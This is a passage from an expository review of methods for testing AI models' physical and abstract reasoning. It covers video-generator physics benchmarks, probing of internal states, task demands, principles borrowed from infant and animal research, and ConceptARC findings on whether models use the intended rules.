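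An error of 77%, like the 0% scores of video models on some GRASP tests, suggests that something made the impossible videos easier to predict. In some of these videos, part of the cloth suddenly freezes, like the pen that stayed in mid-air in InfLevel. Yuan and colleagues also suspect that some violations are visually simpler than the normal event.

### Whether production and preference agree

Yuan and colleagues generated 120 videos with each model and had people rate the physics from 1 to 5. They compared how the models ranked by these ratings and by preference error. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.44. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 72% of pairs of models in the same order. For 12 models with unrelated rankings, τ would fall between −0.43 and 0.43 about 95% of the time, so the agreement is only just distinguishable from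 chance.

Agreement within single scenes ranged from −0.09 for a falling droplet to 0.56 for a cube hitting a pile of spheres. The production and preference measures therefore agree somewhat on which generators are better overall, but much less on which handle a particular kind of event better. Neither result shows whether a given network prefers the events it produces.

### Ratings by people and by software

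Low agreement could also come from errors in the human ratings. People made many mistakes on the original IntPhys, so they can miss violations in generated video too. Agreement among the raters limits how closely any other measure could match them, and Yuan and colleagues do not report it.

Yes-or-no ratings have a different weakness. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it does not break, such as the rules that objects do not float or pass through each other. A video of a ball lying still on a table would get full marks on these questions. Physics-IQ avoids this problem because a still video gets no points for overlap when something should have moved.

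In the *LikePhys* study, automatic judges matched human rankings less closely than preference error did. VideoPhy, a model trained to rate physics as people do, reached a τ of 0.39, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.33. VideoPhy's successor had a τ of −0.09 overall, with 0.70 on one shadow scene and −0.41 on the droplet scene. *PhySimCode* (2026), which tests models that write code to recreate a video, found that measures of pixel similarity agreed with each other but not with human judgements of physics.

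### Information that the output does not reveal

Probes can test a generator without rating its videos. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, probes of a small version of the generator Wan classified single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel correctly 81% of the time on average. Yet in the *LikePhys* study, a larger version of Wan had a preference error of 50.8% on IntPhys, which is no better than guessing. The probes may have picked up the change in image noise that marks impossible IntPhys videos. Running the probes on the videos that Villar-Corrales and colleagues repaired would show how much the probes' accuracy depends on this change.

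Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, used probes to read physical quantities instead of plausibility. They gave three generators simulated videos with added noise. The probes could read a ball's speed and direction and the strength of gravity from the internal states of the generators' networks. The probes were much less accurate at reading gravity from the compressed video that the networks received, so the networks must have computed some of the information about gravity.

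To test whether the networks use such information, Kneifl and colleagues changed the internal states during generation. In all three generators, pushing these states towards the pattern for "rolling right" made some balls roll right that would otherwise have rolled left, while pushing them towards "rolling left" never had this effect. This is better evidence that the networks use the information than a successful probe is, but it covers only direction. The probes also detect the state of a scene, not the laws that connect one state to the next. A network could encode how fast a ball is falling in a video without predicting that balls fall that way.

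### Task demands in language models

Research on language models offers a way to test whether a task prevents a model from showing an ability it has. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) describes a task demand as a challenge unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while presenting the problem as a story adds a task demand.

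One study tested grammar in 13 language models in two ways. In the direct test, a model is right if it gives a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to the same sentence ending in "chairs". In the more demanding test, the model gets a prompt containing both sentences and must say which is more grammatical. Models generally did better on the direct test. Those from two families, Pythia and OLMo, scored little above chance on the more demanding one.

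A difference between two tests could have many causes, so Hu and Frank made a more specific prediction. If extra demands are responsible, they should affect weaker models more, as they affect younger children more. For grammar, the measure was

demand gap = log odds of success on the direct test − log odds on the demanding test

For example, a small model that scores 80% and 50% has a gap of 1.39, and a large one that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.75. The gap shrank with model size for grammar (p = 0.046), predicting a word (p = 0.005), and completing number patterns (p = 0.009), where the less demanding test let the model choose from given answers. The change was not significant for reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer.

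The method does not transfer directly to video. The probabilities of two sentences that differ in one word depend largely on grammar, whereas a diffusion model's error is averaged over the whole video, and most of it has nothing to do with the violation. Measuring preference does not require the network to produce a video, but it may be less sensitive to physics. *PhysicsMind* (2026) reports that generating a physical event is harder than answering questions about it, but this may be due to differences between video generators and question-answering models rather than between the tasks.

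### Missing ability or poor measure

A measure is poor if its result changes when only the procedure has changed. Sora 2's response to better prompts is one example. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* provides another. It had to reconstruct the internal states that a generator would pass through to produce a given video. The probe was right 82% of the time when the reconstruction used 100 steps but only 57% of the time when it used 20, even though the reconstructed video looked much the same. A team that had tried only 20 steps might have concluded that the network contained almost no information about physics.

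If a network can meet the other demands of a task but still makes errors biased towards familiar examples, a missing ability is the better explanation. Kang's generators fit this description. They drew simple scenes almost perfectly within the training range, so poor drawing is unlikely to explain their failure outside it, and their videos resembled the nearest training example.

The evidence about Hunyuan and Wan is less clear, because *LikePhys* compares what models produce with what they prefer only by ranking the models. A better test would give one network a set of opening frames, count how many of its continuations are physically possible, and measure its preference between matched endings to the same scenes. The correct ending should have less motion in half the scenes, so that a bias towards easy prediction cannot raise the score. If the network preferred possible endings but seldom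 produced them, the demands of generation would probably explain the failures. If it produced them reliably but showed no preference for them, the likelihood measure would be flawed.

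## Testing rules taken from infant research and the objections to applying them to AI

Several AI results looked much weaker once someone ran the controls that infant researchers expect from the start, such as asking a model the VSI-Bench questions without showing it the videos. Since 2023, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed making such controls routine. Critics reply that these rules can be biased against machines or hold them to the wrong standard.

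### Minimum conditions for a claim

In "Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models" (2023), the developmental psychologist Michael Frank compared testing a language model to first contact with aliens. He pointed out that psychologists have long studied another alien intelligence, human children. In an online thread that April, Frank (2023) set out what testers should do before saying that a model has an ability, such as reasoning about causes.

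Frank asks for dozens of questions on each ability and dozens of answers from the model, whereas some claims at the time rested on a single screenshot. Testers should also vary the wording, because both children and language models can pass or fail depending on how the task is worded. They should explain why the test measures the ability in question, and add a control task that differs only in not requiring that ability. Psychologists who study false beliefs, for example, compare a story about a person's outdated belief with one about an outdated photograph. A model that fails both probably has a problem that isn't specific to reasoning about minds. Frank later added that the questions should not appear in the model's training data, and that testers should vary settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

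Adding questions and repeating them serve different purposes. If a tester asks I questions R times each, then

(standard error)² = B/I + W/(I × R)

B is the variance between questions in how often the model gets them right, and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. Repeating questions reduces only the second term. If a model always gets the same 24 of 48 questions right and the other 24 wrong, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, whether the tester asks each question once or a thousand times.

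### Mitchell's six principles

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, proposed a broader set of rules in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025 and published them in *AI Magazine* in 2026 as "Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models". The examples here come from Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

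The first principle is that testers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits everywhere. For example, a monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified. A tester of physical reasoning could guard against this tendency by first reporting that a network's prediction error rises when an object vanishes, and only then calling the result "object permanence".

Next, testers should look for other explanations of the same behaviour and design controls for them. Mitchell's examples include the dispute over helpers and hinderers and the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. A German commission judged the ability genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been responding to slight changes in the questioner's expression.

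Mitchell also draws on work by Sunayana Rane and colleagues (2025), who apply principles from animal research to language models. Their case study is transitive inference, or concluding that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C. Animal experiments on this ability need specific controls. If an animal has learned the order of five items, A to E, from neighbouring pairs, choosing A over E proves little, because A has always won and E has always lost. Researchers therefore test B against D, since each has both won and lost.

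The third principle is to vary the test items. Mitchell and Martha Lewis took puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models of the time did much worse. A variation can also reverse the correct answer. *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Several language models correctly inferred that a character who had read only the label would expect chocolate. When the bag was transparent, models failed to infer that the character would know it held popcorn.

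Mitchell's fourth principle is to investigate how a model reaches its answers, and the fifth is to separate competence from performance. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, argue that testers should guard against under-attribution as carefully as over-attribution. In their example, dogs watched someone hide a reward in a container, move the container out of sight and leave the reward there. The dogs often failed to find it, and researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, and they passed other tests. Language models have a comparable problem with large sums because their software splits long numbers into awkward chunks. Splitting the digits from right to left can greatly improve their arithmetic. Testers who suspect such a problem should present the task differently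 and test again, much as Hu and Frank did with grammar.

Finally, Mitchell wants testers to study errors and publish negative results. Errors can reveal patterns that an overall score would not. GPT-4, for example, made more errors when the correct answer was less likely text, even when the task was otherwise equivalent.

In *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023), Anna Ivanova usefully limits the question to which conclusions a test result allows, setting aside whether anyone should attribute mental capacities to a machine at all. According to Georgia Tech, the published version offers 14 methodological considerations.

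### Correct grids and unintended rules

Mitchell's group applied the fourth and fifth principles to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles around the kind of core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants, including ideas about objects and number. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced puzzles that were organized by concept, such as "inside and outside", and meant to be easy for people.

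In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave 480 test grids to three models that newer ones have since replaced: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit for each colour, and had to produce the new grid and state the rule. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

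In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude's stated rule matched it. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digits that represent their colours, and remove the first two. This rule fit every example by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

With text input, o3 produced 76% of the grids correctly, compared with 73% for people. When the grid was correct, o3 stated the intended rule 73% of the time, Gemini 72% and Claude 80%. People did so 91% of the time, but that figure excludes the 19% of their correct answers for which the researchers had no rule they could classify. If none of those answers had come from the intended rule, the figure would be 74%. The true figure is probably higher, because a person can use the right rule and describe it unclearly, but the size of the gap between people and the models is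 uncertain.

The next table covers all the test grids, including those that models got wrong. The figures for rules in the text condition are derived from the published breakdown.

| Solver and input | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 57% |
| Claude, text | 55% | 58% |
| Gemini, text | 60% | 46% |
| o3, images | 29% | 40% |
| Claude, images | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini, images | 6% | 24% |
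| People, images | 73% | 54% or more |

With text, o3 produced the correct grid about 20 percentage points more often than Claude but stated the intended rule no more often. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Many of their errors came from misreading the image, such as getting its dimensions wrong. Accuracy therefore overstated o3's grasp of the intended concepts with text and understated it with images.

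### Whether the stated rules explain the answers

A model could state one rule after using a different one to produce its grid. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the grid matched the stated rule in 92–98% of classifiable cases with text, counting correct and incorrect grids together. They conclude that the stated rules are a reasonable guide to how the models reached their answers.

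This argument is weakest for correct grids, because the intended rule and an unintended one can produce the same answer, so a match doesn't show which rule the model used. Wrong grids are more informative, because the intended rule would have produced a different grid. About half of o3's wrong grids in the text condition came with an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. If that rule predicts the wrong grid, it probably guided the answer. Mitchell still calls such descriptions only a first approximation to an explanation.

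A model's stated rule also describes a single attempt and may not reflect a fixed strategy. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 grids, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54–56% of cases, although the overall proportions of each category stayed stable.

Replacing the digits with symbols tests whether a model relies on them, without using the model's own description. In a preliminary experiment, this lowered GPT-5.2's average score from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on a harder set. Beger and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the digits, but strings of unfamiliar symbols may also be harder to process for unrelated reasons. Swapping which digit stands for which colour would be a better control, because the text would look as familiar as before.

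Testers can also include more test grids for each rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software to generate new puzzles and used it to make 1,600, each with ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

Occasional slips could explain some of this. A solver that always knew the rule but slipped on 5% of grids would get all ten right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A slip rate of about 14% would lower that to 23%, but the solver would still get 86% of the grids right. Qwen's 63% is too low for such slips to be the whole explanation.

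### Whether scepticism is a bias

The philosophers Cameron Buckner, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn that a preference for lean explanations can itself be a bias. Testers who assume that a machine must be using a trick will keep looking for one when it succeeds, but when it fails they will not look for causes other than a lack of ability. In *Against LLM Reductionism*, Grunewald (2023) objects to calling language models "just" pattern matchers because the phrase implies that they cannot learn general methods, and he cites evidence that they can.

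Bayes' rule shows where such a bias enters:

odds of rich over lean after the test = odds before × P(result | rich) / P(result | lean)

If the lean and rich explanations predict the result equally well, the odds do not change, and a tester who then chooses either one is relying entirely on a prior opinion. The objection is therefore a good reason not to favor the lean explanation by default. But it does not justify skipping the control, because only a result that the two explanations predict differently can change the odds.

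Testers can reduce the bias by scrutinising people as closely as they scrutinise models. In the ConceptARC study, people saw colours, so they could not have used the digits as a shortcut. They might have done so if they had seen the text, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning the inference from high scores on text to humanlike reasoning, which is unsafe whether or not people would use the same shortcut. This defends their conclusion about models, but their comparison with people remains uneven.

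### Human reasoning as the standard

A second objection is that a machine does not need to reason as people do. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and design tests for it instead. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a recent article in *Science* also proposes moving away from asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing AI systems in relation to human cognitive abilities.

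Two ConceptARC puzzles show why an unintended rule should not automatically be considered worse. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to change a magenta cell if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. This rule could work on many new grids, because an area that reaches the edge without crossing a shape's outline is outside that shape, whatever its size or form. The researchers nevertheless treat it as a substitute for the concept of containment. Claude's rule for another puzzle was less general. It identified the bottom shape in a stack by how densely its colour filled the surrounding rectangle, which worked in that puzzle but would fail on similar ones where density does not indicate position.

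It is better to judge a rule by how well it works in new cases than by how human it sounds, unless the purpose is to predict or explain human behaviour. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar reasoning can be valuable in science, for example in predicting protein structures. They argue that AI needs to share the concepts of the people who work with it. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test how well people and models work together.

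Some users may not care how a model passes a test as long as it does its job. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes measuring performance on a concrete task, such as filtering spam, from gathering evidence of a general capacity. For a spam filter, a trial on the mail it will receive is more useful than a theory of how it works. How a model works matters more when conditions change or when someone claims it has a general ability. A robot that has learned where boxes usually end up may do well in one warehouse and fail in another, and a score from the first warehouse would not show this.

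### Infants and models as test subjects

The differences between infants and models make some rules easier to follow and others harder.

| Practice in infant research | With a model |
|---|---|
| Repeat the test and add controls | Easier, because the same network can take every version |
| Test many different subjects | Harder for large models, because each new subject needs its own training run |
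| Keep sessions short to avoid tiredness | Pointless for a network that starts each test afresh |
| Use unfamiliar objects and events | Harder if the training data are secret |
| Control earlier experience | Easier for anyone who can train the model |
| Judge which lean explanations are plausible | Harder, because models can use cues that people would not notice |

Running one model a thousand times is more like testing one infant a thousand times than testing a thousand infants. The results show how that model behaves, but not whether another network with the same design and training data would behave the same way.

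Infant researchers must decide when a baby is too fussy to include, and AI testers must decide which responses to count. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60% on the text version of ConceptARC without tools when Beger and colleagues required the requested format, and 73% when they accepted correct grids in other formats. Researchers in both fields should set these rules before seeing the results.

Ensuring novelty is a more serious problem. An experimenter can build a toy that no infant has seen, but a language model's training text may include a description of the experiment. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) adapts classic experiments with children for Google's LaMDA. It recommends using new materials to control for past experience, but LaMDA's training text may well have included published accounts of the original experiments.

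Even with new puzzles, researchers cannot tell exactly how much a leak has raised a score. The pretrained models tested by Mondorf and colleagues averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new puzzles. Some of the drop could come from leaked answers, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For instance, they often show a count as stripes drawn over the grid, while the originals typically use separate bars. The models ranked similarly on both sets, so a leak that helped only a few of them is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

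Researchers who train their own networks can control what the networks experience, whereas nobody can raise the same infant twice with different amounts of experience. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network called VARC on three examples of each new puzzle, and it got 18% of the test grids right. With 24 examples, it got 77%. To test object permanence, researchers could similarly leave out every training video in which one object hides another.

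Researchers can also inspect a network's internal states. In Qwen3.5-27B, the state for a puzzle was closer to that for another puzzle requiring the same kind of action, such as moving or recolouring objects, than to that for a puzzle requiring a different action in up to 73% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. At the same layer, the figure for puzzles that shared a concept was 65%. Mondorf and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, and suggest changing the states to see whether the answers change too.

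An infant has a human brain and will normally grow into an adult who knows that hidden objects persist, so early signs of that knowledge are plausible. Researchers have no such biological grounds for a rich interpretation of a network. Lean explanations are also harder to dismiss for a network than for an infant. A five-month-old almost certainly cannot see the change in image noise that marks the impossible IntPhys videos, but a network might respond to it.
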